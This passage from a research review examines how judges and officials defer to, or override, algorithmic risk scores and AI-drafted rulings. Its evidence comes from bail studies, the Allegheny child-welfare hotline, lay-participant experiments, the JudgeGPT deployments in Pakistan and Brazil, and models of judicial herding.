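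The tool's 90 will include some people she detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. To estimate this, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random within a shift, so that each judge saw similar defendants. When a judge released nearly everyone below a certain score, the researchers could see how that whole group behaved. Where no judge was lenient enough, they plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent. They repeated this for a range of scores.

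They estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, 10 per cent did better, and 69 per cent did worse than if they had released defendants at random. On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the tool had chosen the same number of people to release.

The comparison with random release is much the less reliable of the two. The 69 per cent has a standard error of 14 points, and it drops to 41 per cent without the adjustment for the time and shift of the hearing. It also depends on an estimate that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Since 15.9 per cent of those actually released did so, this estimate implies that the 17 per cent who stayed in jail would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9 per cent if released. That is hard to believe, because they had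 roughly twice as many previous arrests as the people released. The margin of error around 14.7 is wide enough to allow a more plausible rate of about 20 per cent for the jailed defendants.

A rough check that requires no extrapolation also supports the comparison with the tool. Judges released 88 per cent of the people the tool recommended releasing, and about 14 per cent of those released committed misconduct. If the judges had released the other 12 per cent as well and detained everyone else, they would have released about as many people as they did. For the misconduct rate to reach the judges' 15.9 per cent, about 30 per cent of that additional group would have had to commit misconduct, twice the rate of the rest. That would require judges to have been remarkably good at spotting dangerous people with low scores.

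A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 after the researchers allowed for noise, so skill doesn't seem to have been a matter of luck. How often a judge departed had no significant relationship with her skill, which makes counting departures a doubtful way to detect a moutonnier judge or an independent one. Years of experience didn't predict skill either. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but that result becomes uncertain when the analysis includes other characteristics.

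### What the better judges noticed

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the best 10 per cent, so the researchers formed a looser group of "high-skill" judges. The evidence that these judges did worse than the tool was weaker than it was for the others. This group handled 21 per cent of the cases and probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the tool.

Judges generally decided before the hearing, using a report that listed the scores, the facts behind them and some facts the tool didn't use. The two groups treated the facts behind the scores almost identically but differed over the rest. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each item changed a defendant's chance of release compared with otherwise similar defendants.

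| Item in the report | High-skill judges | Other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-state address | −3.3 | −9.1 |
| No telephone number | −6.4 | −9.6 |
| Violent charge involving an adult | −4.4 | −2.0 |
| Aggravating circumstances | −0.5 | +2.3 |

According to Angelova and colleagues, an out-of-state address or a missing telephone number barely predicts misconduct, while violent charges and aggravating circumstances, such as a threat to a witness, do predict it. The weaker judges therefore gave too much weight to addresses and telephone numbers and too little to charges and circumstances, though chance could explain the difference over telephone numbers. They were slightly more likely to release people with aggravating circumstances, which is less odd than it may seem because the comparison already accounts for whether a pretrial officer had recommended overriding the tool, almost always in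 order to detain. That recommendation lowered the chance of release by more than 20 points in both groups, and officers often made it because of the same circumstances.

In 31 per cent of the cases in which judges detained someone the tool would have released, one of these officers had recommended overriding the tool. Some of those judges were probably deferring to the officer rather than deciding independently.

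The four items in the table explain only a little of the gap between the weaker judges and the tool. Misconduct among the people these judges released was 3.5 points higher than under the tool. Consistent habits in using the recorded information, including these items, account for about 1 point of this. The remaining 2.5 points came from facts that nobody recorded or from inconsistency, so teaching judges to ignore out-of-state addresses probably wouldn't make many of them good forecasters.

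Judges were inconsistent partly because they reacted to earlier, unrelated cases. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Judges in the weaker group then released fewer of the other defendants who came before them. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, then returned to normal. Judges in the better group didn't react, although the difference between the groups was borderline and could be due to chance. Across all the judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct to justify this.

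The better judges may also have benefited from the conditions they set. They were 12.8 points more likely to order pretrial supervision and 9.3 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment, and they demanded money less often. If supervision gets people to court, a judge who uses it well will look better than the tool at predicting who turns up, although her real skill is choosing conditions. The difference hardly matters to a defendant, but it is important to anyone who wants to know whether her overrides rested on a better forecast.

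The comparison also assumes that judges followed the law and cared only about misconduct. A judge who detained a homeless man because she feared for him on the street would count as a poor forecaster. The researchers found similar results when they counted only new arrests, only violent ones or the social cost of each offence, and when they looked separately at defendants of different races and ages. When they counted only missed hearings, the share of judges who did worse than the tool fell to 76 per cent. These checks make it unlikely that unusual priorities explain all of the gap between the judges and the tool, but such priorities may explain some of it.

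### Judges who decided without the algorithm

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used differences in leniency between New York City bail judges to study how well the judges predicted risk without the researchers' algorithm. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise it, the judges had most trouble with the riskiest defendants. They were prone to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. The additional people jailed by stricter judges came from the whole range of predicted risk rather than being the next riskiest. In the researchers' simulations, an algorithm could have cut crime (here mostly missed hearings) by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime.

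Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than the judges did. It reproduced their usual response to a given set of facts but not their variation from case to case, which suggests that much of that variation was noise. A judge who departs from a calculated outcome because a defendant "feels different" may be adding more noise.

But a judge can disagree with an algorithm without making a mistake, because she may have information it lacks or care more about some outcomes than its designers did. Rambachan (2022) argues in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison shows errors only under strong assumptions. All the judges must weigh detention against misconduct in the same way, they must do so for every kind of defendant, and their private information must not differ from one judge to another. If some judges are more reluctant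 to jail a parent, for instance, pooling all the judges' decisions may make that reluctance look like error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the simulated gains held up when the researchers allowed for judges' possible concern about jobs and marriages, which answers part of this objection.

Rambachan's own test gives the judge much more benefit of the doubt. Suppose a judge releases defendants from one group, and 40 per cent of them miss court. She detains defendants from another group, of whom at most 30 per cent would have missed court, even on the most pessimistic estimate. She has accepted a higher risk than the one she refused. If the groups differ only in something that should affect her estimate of the risk, such as their record of missed hearings, then neither a general taste for leniency nor private information can explain both choices.

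Rambachan still has to assume which facts affect a decision only through the judge's estimate of risk. Without such an assumption, he shows, any pattern of decisions is defensible, because the judge might care more about some defendants than others. He also has to limit how badly the detained defendants could have behaved if released, and he uses the near-random assignment of cases to do this. The published version, *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024), estimates that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The other judges may also be making mistakes that the test is not strict enough to detect.

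The 20 per cent and 90 per cent figures measure different things in different cities. The first is the share of judges whose decisions no permitted explanation can account for, and the second is the share whose predictions are less accurate than a tool's.

Rambachan also found that the mistakes were concentrated among defendants with very low or very high predicted risk. Replacing judges with an algorithm in only those cases did at least as well as the existing system, however he weighed missed hearings against detention. Replacing them in all cases did worse under some weightings. So a departure may deserve more suspicion when the prediction is extreme than when the case is close.

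In Dane County, by contrast, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that when Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations with human decisions, the tool made more errors and was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail. On that evidence, a commissioner who followed every recommendation would have done worse. But the comparison doesn't hold the release rate fixed, so it penalises the tool for where the county drew the line between release and cash bail. Angelova and colleagues' method would test only whether the tool ranked defendants correctly. A judge can be right to override a recommendation because its threshold is too severe, even if the score behind it ranks defendants better than she does.

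### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed how officials respond to wrong scores in real cases. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied the county's child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, staff saw a score from 1 to 20 for most families. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. The county later discovered that its system had been filling in certain facts as zero, which made some families' scores wrong. Most of the errors were small, but some changed whether a case carried the label.

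Staff investigated 66 per cent of all cases shown to them as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The 66 per cent includes the mistaken labels, so the rate for correct ones must have been somewhat higher. Staff therefore overrode wrong labels more often than right ones, even though overriding a label meant going to a supervisor. The 57 per cent doesn't measure how much staff deferred to the label, because many of the mislabelled families had fairly high scores and staff might have investigated them anyway.

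Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases showing a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, and about 30 per cent of the others. Of the families investigated, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others, so the staff's suspicions were often sound. Except at the very top of the scale, staff treated a score that was too high much like a correct one.

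They took some account of the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71 per cent of truly high-risk cases, up from 58 per cent, while the overall rate of investigation stayed at about 45 per cent.

Staff may have been worse at detecting the errors than they appear. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores afterwards, and the information about a family can change as a case develops. If an investigation uncovered facts that raised the later score, some families would look underscored because staff had investigated them. The researchers think such changes mattered less than the fault itself.

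How far this applies to judges depends on what else they can see. The hotline staff had heard the call, could search the database used to calculate the score, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the database helped, but they leave open how much the earlier experience mattered and whether staff hired later would do as well. Dane County's commissioner could likewise check several of the facts himself. Utah's judges had the officer's paragraph but no lawyers to question it, so they had fewer ways to notice that a score was wrong. The Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing ranges could have redone the sums, yet the errors still changed some sentences, because access to the right information helps only if a judge has a reason to look at it.

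The decisions also differ in their consequences. An unnecessary investigation is unpleasant for a family, but a social worker may close it after a visit, so staff have a reason to distrust low scores more than high ones. A bail judge who distrusts low scores in the same way will keep people in jail.

### A score that suits the judge

Selective adherence is more troubling than discounting every score by the same amount, which is at least predictable. A person who adheres selectively decides how much weight to give a score after seeing whether she likes it. The harsher departures for Black defendants in Virginia and Kentucky may be examples. The Allegheny staff showed no sign of selective adherence. After they began using the tool, they investigated more of the high-risk cases among both Black and white children, with a slightly larger increase for white children, and the poverty of a family's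 neighbourhood made no visible difference.

Judges may also follow a score more closely when they need political protection. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual habits soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so there is little sign that the judges had become better at using the tool. A more natural reading is that releasing someone against a recommendation had become politically risky.

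A recommendation can protect a lenient judge too. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a mistake does less harm to the judge, who can point to the recommendation if the defendant commits another crime. In the earlier model of blame, the recommendation reduces the blame for wrongly lenient decisions without changing anyone's view of the defendant.

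A judge can depart from the score often and still use it as cover. Suppose she decides 100 cases entirely by herself, and the score happens to match her decision in 70. She mentions the score in her reasons for those 70, and in the other 30 she explains why this defendant is different. The 70 defendants will still believe that a calculation decided their case, and their lawyers will find her decisions harder to attack than if she had given only her own opinion.

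Another judge with the same follow rate might be letting the tool change her decisions, but only toward detention. Suppose 20 of her 100 cases are close, and the tool recommends detention in ten of them and release in ten. Without the tool, she would detain five people from each group. With it, she accepts all ten recommendations to detain, because they reassure her, but disregards the ten to release and still detains five of those people. She now detains 15 people in the close cases instead of 10. If she also departs from the tool in 25 of her other 80 cases, she has 30 departures out of 100 and looks just as independent as the first judge.

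## What do controlled experiments show about automated advice and AI drafts?

In a controlled experiment the researcher chooses the advice, knows when it is wrong, and can compare people who saw it with people who didn't, but the subjects are seldom judges. Lay people rarely change a forecast of reoffending after seeing a program's forecast, though wrong advice sways them more if they see it before forming their own view. Law students who checked court files with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes. Serving judges in Pakistan took part in a much larger experiment, but it measured their output and the quality of their writing, not how often they adopted the AI's errors.

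### Forecasts of reoffending

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) asked lay people to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants answered unaided, then saw a computer program's forecast and answered again. The researchers told them the program was right 68 per cent of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants changed their predictions in 7 per cent of cases.

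The 7 per cent is a share of all cases, not just of disagreements, so it makes participants look more indifferent to the program than they may have been. Suppose a participant would be right in 60 cases out of 100 on her own, and her errors are independent of the program's. The two would disagree in about 46 cases, so seven changes would mean she switched in roughly one disagreement in seven. The program would be right in 27 of those 46. She would do better to switch every time, but never switching would lose her only eight correct answers in 100, because the program is not much more accurate than she is.

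Green and Chen (2019) found that lay people who received an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. The participants couldn't have been drawing on facts that the algorithm lacked, as a judge can. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that participants in laboratory prediction studies usually see only a tidy set of relevant facts, without the police reports and victim statements that reach a real courtroom. On average, then, Green and Chen's participants relied on the algorithm too little.

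The average hides a worse problem, which is selective adherence. Agudo and colleagues report that Green and Chen's participants followed the algorithm more readily when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. The harsher departures for Black offenders in Virginia were hard to interpret because judges might have heard something about the offender that the data omitted, but that was not possible in this experiment.

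### Seeing the advice first

Grgić-Hlača's participants gave an answer before they saw the forecast, and the order seems to matter. In another 2019 experiment, Green and Chen asked participants to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100, the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants who gave an estimate, saw the algorithm's assessment and then revised their own were the most accurate, ahead of those who saw the assessment first and those who never saw it.

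Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters if people see wrong advice before or after they judge a case. For the first of two experiments, they recruited 150 lay people in Spain to judge whether defendants were guilty of homicide, threats or trespassing. In each case, participants read seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, five clearly and two more ambiguously. About half of the participants saw an erroneous assessment from a supposed AI system before they judged the case, and the rest saw it afterwards. In these experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy most when people saw it first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in a low-stakes task, choosing which ingredient in a dish contained the most carbohydrate.

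These results support the earlier suspicion that experiments in which people answer before seeing the advice understate deference in court, because judges in Dane County and Maryland saw the number first. The participants were also lay people, who may not respond as judges do. Agudo and colleagues justify using them by citing research by Green and Chen in which lay people and professionals behaved alike, but experience partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions about mammograms.

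### When a judge and an AI disagree

In Japan, lay judges help professional judges decide both the verdict and the sentence. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) asked whether lay people in that position would defer more to an experienced judge or to an AI trained on a large body of case law. They expected people to prefer the judge when a case called for sympathy.

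Members of the public took part in two online experiments, 1,735 in one and 1,731 in the other. In the first, some participants read about a woman who strangled her violent husband in his sleep, and others about a woman who strangled her chronically ill husband because she was fed up with him. The second experiment contrasted a man who killed his terminally ill mother, who wanted to die, with a man who killed his mother because she was pressing him to leave the house. In every case, a judge and an AI disagreed, one recommending prison and the other a suspended sentence. Participants then chose a number from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

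Swapping the two recommendations made no significant difference in either experiment, but the story made a large difference. The average answer was 3.4 for the woman with the violent husband and 5.2 for the other woman. For the two sons, the averages were 3.6 and 6.0.

Watamura and colleagues conclude that people deferred equally to the judge and the AI. Their design can't establish that, because participants who gave both recommendations equal weight would end up roughly where they started, as would participants who ignored both. To distinguish these two cases, the researchers would have needed groups that saw only one recommendation. They also excluded 948 people from the first experiment and 871 from the second, more than half of each sample, for wrongly answering at least one of three simple questions about the story. The people who remained had read carefully, and careful readers may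 be less likely to rely on advice.

Watamura and colleagues describe an experiment by Hayashi and colleagues with a different result. Citizens acting as jurors in a robbery and homicide case deferred to sentencing requests from both experts and an AI, but gave the human experts more weight in the more serious decisions. The two teams' results are compatible if people respond to advice from one side but rely on the facts when their advisers contradict each other. A judge who reads a single score or draft has no second adviser whose disagreement might prompt her to rely on the facts.

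### Two buttons in Catalonia

Officials in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. They see the tool's rating first, then press one button to validate it or another to modify it. This order produced the most errors in Agudo's experiments. Saura and Aragó (2021), cited by Agudo and colleagues, reported that officials disagreed with the tool only 3.2 per cent of the time. By comparison, Dane County's commissioner rejected about a quarter of his tool's recommendations.

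Critics also point out that only about 18 of every 100 prisoners whom RisCanvi classed as high-risk went on to reoffend. The label could still be fair. If, say, 9 per cent of all prisoners reoffended, a group in which 18 per cent did would be twice as risky as average. So the figure doesn't mean that officials should have overridden the other 82 ratings. The danger is that officials will read the label as a forecast that a particular prisoner will commit a crime. Agudo and colleagues think officials probably don't know the 18 per cent figure, since the system doesn't display it.

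The 96.8 per cent figure also measures only how often officials agreed with the rating, not how often it influenced them. If most prisoners are plainly low-risk, officials would have agreed with most of the ratings anyway. Even so, two people who assessed prisoners separately would probably disagree more than once in 31 cases, so some deference seems likely. The two buttons may encourage it, because an official who modifies a rating, rather than validating it, has to decide what it should be and perhaps explain it to a superior.

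Experiments with similar tools mostly suggest less compliance. Agudo and colleagues include in this group a 2022 user study by Portela and colleagues, as well as work by Grgić-Hlača and by Green and Chen. The setting may explain the contrast more than the tools do. Participants in an online study never have to defend overriding a program, and they haven't spent years watching colleagues press "validate".

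### Law students and a cited recommendation

Language models can now advise on tasks that risk scores don't cover, such as checking whether the papers in a file prove what the claimant alleges. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6 per cent of debt-collection cases. When a defendant doesn't respond, the company that bought the debt can ask for a *default judgment*, an uncontested ruling in its favour. Court staff have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. Inattention should do the most damage in uncontested cases like these.

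Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 such cases in which the court had ruled for the debt buyer. In 4 per cent, they found defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In another check, 10 per cent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the award.

The team then built an assistant with GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI. For each requirement, the assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation linked to passages quoted from the file. Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly chose which students had the assistant. The table shows the share of correct decisions on five of the seven requirements.

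| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date proved, claim in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Outstanding balance proved | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address proved | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Ownership of the debt proved | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Request matches the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Across all seven requirements, the assistant raised students' accuracy from about 88 to 94 per cent and cut the time they spent by a quarter. Students adopted fewer than half of its wrong recommendations. Worledge and colleagues counted over-reliance only where students accepted a wrong recommendation and students without the assistant had got the answer right, which happened a few times for each requirement.

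Students also made mistakes by departing from correct advice. At the rates in the experiment, the assistant would have been wrong about 106 times in 1,428 checks, and the students who used it would have been wrong about 90 times. They adopted fewer than half of the assistant's 106 errors, so a good part of their 90 mistakes must have come from rejecting correct recommendations. For the requirement in the table's last row, they would have done slightly better by accepting every recommendation.

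The errors were the assistant's own, so the test is more realistic than one with planted mistakes, but there were too few to give a precise rate of adoption. Court staff know the task better than students do, which should help them, but they have less than half the time, and hurried reviewers tend to skip steps such as following a link to the original page. Unaided students seemed more sceptical than the court. They rejected 8 of 11 files with the gravest defects, whereas the court had granted all 92 requests in one part of the audit, although six had such defects. Court staff had evidently been accepting the debt buyers' paperwork even without AI.

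Two older experiments with law students also suggest that the form of AI help matters. Nielsen and colleagues (2024) gave 206 students legal complaints to read. AI highlighting cut their time by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Choi and colleagues (2024) found that 59 students drafted much faster with GPT-4, with small or insignificant changes in quality.

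### Serving judges in Pakistan

Unlike most of these studies, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) used judges as participants. The researchers randomly divided 1,559 serving trial judges in Pakistan, about half of the country's total, into three groups. They gave 1,197 judges access to an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. Another 180 got access but took only a general course on law and technology, and 182 took the general course without access. JudgeGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searched a library of about 129,000 rulings and statutes, which it cited in footnotes.

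Districts with more judges in the fully trained group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 per cent. Appeals fell slightly. The judges' opinions contained more text that a detection program classified as AI-generated, and the quality of the opinions seemed to improve a little. A language model assessed quality by comparing opinions each judge wrote before and after the experiment. The pooled views of two Pakistani lawyers matched the model's choice 71 per cent of the time, about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other.

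These results count against the fear that judges with a chatbot will start issuing obviously bad rulings, but they are weak evidence about whether judges defer to it. Mehmood and colleagues planted no errors, so they could not measure how often judges would adopt them. Litigants also appeal only if they can afford to and think they might win, and a more polished judgment may discourage them whether or not it is right. The judges submitted the opinions themselves as part of a course, and may have chosen work they were proud of. The researchers had also helped create the tool they evaluated.

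In the chat logs, judges mostly asked JudgeGPT to explain legal concepts and help with writing. Those who had the specific training used it more to improve and summarise text and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. A judge who has already reached her decision and asks for clearer sentences has little opportunity to defer on the outcome. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, wrote and released 130 pages of findings before he asked an AI tool to draft its own version.

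Other American judges have been less careful. According to *Due Processing*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out invented quotations, allegations that nobody had made and misstated case outcomes. The institute attributes this to automation bias. The rulings show that fabricated material can get past a judge's review, but we don't know how many AI-assisted rulings contained no fabrications, or how many contained errors that no litigant noticed.

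Newer models outperform the ones used in JudgeGPT and the Los Angeles assistant. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may not be easier to catch, because people check a system least when it has usually been right.

### Drafting in Brazilian courts

Brazil's courts have moved beyond testing AI. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), an article unrelated to the Pakistani tool, describes a judiciary with 83.8 million active cases. Each judge closes more than 2,000 a year, or about 8.6 final rulings per working day, in addition to making procedural decisions. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than an hour per ruling, even if the judge does nothing else.

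Some judges first used ChatGPT and similar products on their own, often through personal subscriptions, to summarise files, compare witness statements or find case law. Courts then built their own systems. In Rio de Janeiro's state court, a judge can ask ASSIS for a draft decision based on the case file and existing rulings. The labour courts have ChatJT, which helps judges write rulings in line with precedent. Logos drafts rulings at the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for non-constitutional matters. At the Supreme Court, MARIA drafts summaries and headnotes of opinions, which the justices can edit.

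Judges could defer to ASSIS on the outcome of a case, but not to MARIA. MARIA's headnotes summarise opinions that already exist, so a justice who accepts one unread may misdescribe her decision but won't change who won. ASSIS can give a judge a complete draft before she has decided. Since March 2025, national rules have required human review of AI text before it enters a decision and have barred judges from asking a model what the outcome should be. But a draft ruling has to favour one side, so unless the judge states the outcome when she asks for the draft, the model will supply one, and she will read it before she decides.

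Ferrari and colleagues present the tools as aids that leave authority with the judge. Isabela Ferrari is a federal judge who helped write the 2025 rules, so she knows the system well and has a stake in its reputation. A court could test whether judges keep that authority by comparing each draft with the signed ruling and recording how often the judge changed the result as well as the wording. A low rate of changes would need the same caution as RisCanvi's 3.2 per cent.

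Other institutions are giving people a similar role. Suttle (2026) reports in *Judge Dread?* that IBM is working with German regional courts on systems that include judgment drafting. The American Arbitration Association has launched a service in which AI leads and a human arbitrator's task is to "review and validate" its output, much as Catalonia's officials validate a rating.

### Is a reasoned draft harder to reject?

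There is good reason to suspect that a draft with reasons will sway a judge more than a score does. The simplest reason is that departing from a draft takes extra work. Suppose the reasons for a ruling take 30 minutes to write, whichever side wins. With only a score, a judge spends that time whether or not she follows it. With a draft, she can check and sign it in five minutes, so departing from it takes 25 minutes longer. At the Brazilian pace of 8.6 rulings a day, rejecting every draft would add more than three and a half hours to her daily work.

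A draft also influences which facts the judge has in mind. In the compensation example, a draft that awards 8,000 euros might mention the claimant's quick return to work and leave out the medical report describing a more serious injury. Citations like those in the Los Angeles assistant protect her against false statements, but every sentence in this draft could be true. She would discover the missing report only by going through the file.

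Judges sometimes change their minds while writing, when the reasons turn out not to support the result they had planned. A judge who is given a ready-made justification loses this test of her reasoning, and fluent writing can hide a faulty argument. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), experts marked language models' attempts at the qualifying exam for the Polish board that hears public-procurement appeals. GPT-4.1, the model behind the Los Angeles assistant, did best, with 37 points out of 100. One comment on its ruling was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully." The experts warned that less experienced lawyers would be fooled, but the study didn't test this.

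But reasons can also make it easier to depart from a draft. They can show a judge that it relies on a repealed statute or misreads a contract, which she couldn't tell from a bare figure of 8,000 euros. Worledge and colleagues cite several studies in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations, but also research suggesting that explanations could reduce over-reliance when they helped people check the evidence. If that holds for judges, a draft's effect will depend on how easily they can verify it, and a long, smooth argument with few references would carry the greatest risk of over-reliance.

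An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving judges the same files and the same recommended results, some of them wrong. One group would see only the result, another would also see a reasoned draft supporting it, and a third would see two drafts, one for each side. If a reasoned draft increases deference, judges with one draft should adopt more errors than judges with only the result. If judges defer mainly to save effort, a second draft should remove most of that difference, since either decision would then take five minutes. Neither the Los Angeles experiment nor the Pakistani one made this comparison, so it is still a hypothesis that judges defer more to a reasoned draft than to a result alone.

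If the hypothesis is right, it matters what biases the drafts. Suttle and his colleague David Lillis took appeal cases that had divided real judges in Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States. They had four language models of varying quality act as advocates and others act as judges, and repeated this 24,000 times, assigning the advocates at random. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and more than 90 per cent of the time, depending on which model judged. Suttle acknowledges that human judges might be just as easy to persuade. But a judge who uses an AI draft may read the better lawyer's argument twice, and the second time it will appear to be a neutral assistant's view.

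## Does following the same calculation make rulings converge and the law stand still?

If every judge in a country consults the same flawed program, its flaw can affect thousands of rulings, and later versions of the program may be trained on those rulings. Simple models suggest that a shared calculation will bring awards closer together and slow the law's response to new ideas, but will stop the law from changing only in extreme conditions. The evidence that it slows the law is almost entirely theoretical.

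### How courts can herd without software

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explain how sensible people can all make the same mistake by copying one another. An *informational cascade* begins when a person's best choice is to follow her predecessors, whatever her own information suggests.

Suppose several judges must decide, one after another, whether a new kind of contract is valid. No judge's ruling binds the others. Each judge forms a view that is right 70 per cent of the time, and sees how earlier judges ruled but not what they privately thought.

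1. The first judge follows her own view.
2. The second judge can work out the first judge's view from her ruling. If he agrees, he rules the same way. If he disagrees, the two views cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If both ruled that the contract is valid, the third judge does too, even if she thinks it is invalid. Her view is outweighed by the first judge's view and probably the second's, and the chance that the contract is valid is still about 57 per cent.
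4. The fourth judge knows that the third would have ruled this way regardless, so her ruling tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was and does the same, as does everyone after him.

If the first two judges disagree, the third is in the same position as the first. With these numbers, the judges eventually settle on the right answer about 75 per cent of the time and on the wrong one the rest of the time. A hundred nearly unanimous rulings are therefore hardly more reliable than one judge's opinion. If the hundred judges had studied the question separately and then voted, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

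These herds are also fragile, because a long line of rulings contains little information. Public evidence slightly weaker than one judge's own view is enough to make the next judge consult her own view again. In one of Bikhchandani and colleagues' examples, people acting alone are right 75 per cent of the time, and the thousandth person has an 81 per cent chance of being in a correct cascade. That chance rises to 86 per cent if public evidence arrives on average once per thousand people, and to 98 per cent if it arrives ten times per thousand.

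Daughety and Reinganum (1999), in *Stampede to Judgment*, apply similar reasoning to appeals courts. Each court has some private information about how the supreme court interprets the law, and also sees what other appeals courts have decided. As those decisions accumulate, later courts rely more on them and less on their own information. In the paper's example, six federal appeals courts upheld a basic provision of an American law before the Supreme Court found the provision unconstitutional. Supreme courts rarely review questions on which lower courts agree, so this herding may persist, and a ruling that would end it is least likely when every court has joined in.

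Six courts can also reach the same wrong answer separately, if the law looks sound to each of them. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Should Avoid Herd Mentality and a Default to Precedent*, an opinion piece about insurance claims for businesses closed by Covid-19, complains that courts cited the number of earlier rulings rather than their reasoning, which is a more direct sign of herding. Even that isn't conclusive, since a judge may find the reasoning persuasive but cite the number to save time.

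Unlike the people in the cascade model, judges publish their reasons. If the third judge writes that she would have held the contract invalid but for the two earlier rulings, the fourth learns something from her. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when people can see their predecessors' private information, enough contrary evidence will eventually change their behaviour. An average of past results leaves out these reasons, so a court that starts relying on software to calculate one may become more like the people in the model.

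### One error for every judge

When a shared tool makes an error, all the judges receive it at once, including the first, whereas in a cascade the error passes from one judge to the next. Suppose a tool is right about legal questions like this one 80 per cent of the time, while each judge is still right 70 per cent of the time. A judge who cares only about being right will follow the tool whenever they disagree, unless she has unusually strong evidence. If a hundred judges do this, there is an 80 per cent chance that all of them will be right and a 20 per cent chance that all will be wrong.

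If they decided separately without the tool, about 30 of the hundred would be wrong every time. They would make more errors on average, but their disagreement would give a higher court a reason to settle the question. With the tool, the higher court may not hear of any disagreement.

A slightly worse tool might even serve the courts better. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the first person to decide is a little better informed than the rest, the others copy her without revealing their own information. If she is a little worse informed, the second person follows his own view, and later people can learn from both.

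Judges may also rely on a shared figure because they want to agree with one another. Shadmehr, Shahshahani and Cameron, in *Coordination and Innovation in Judiciaries*, study judges who have no authority over one another but want the law to be both correct and consistent. These judges give extra weight to anything they can all see, because it helps them predict what their colleagues will do. In 1970, a federal appeals court in Washington held that tenants could defend themselves against eviction for unpaid rent if the landlord had failed to keep the home habitable. State courts across the country adopted the rule although it didn't bind them. But a prominent opinion can spread a mistake. In 2007 Richard Posner, a well-known appeals judge, wrote that attaching a GPS tracker to a car was not a "search" under the Constitution. Most courts took the same view, which was later reversed.

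Shadmehr and colleagues write about prominent opinions and precedents, but a tool's figure should work in much the same way if every judge knows her colleagues have also seen it. Suppose a judge's own information and the tool are equally reliable. If she cares only about being right, she should give each half the weight. If she cares equally about being right and being close to her colleagues, she would give the tool two thirds of the weight under the economic model that Shadmehr and colleagues adapt. She relies on it a little more because she expects her colleagues to rely on it, and they reason about her in the same way.

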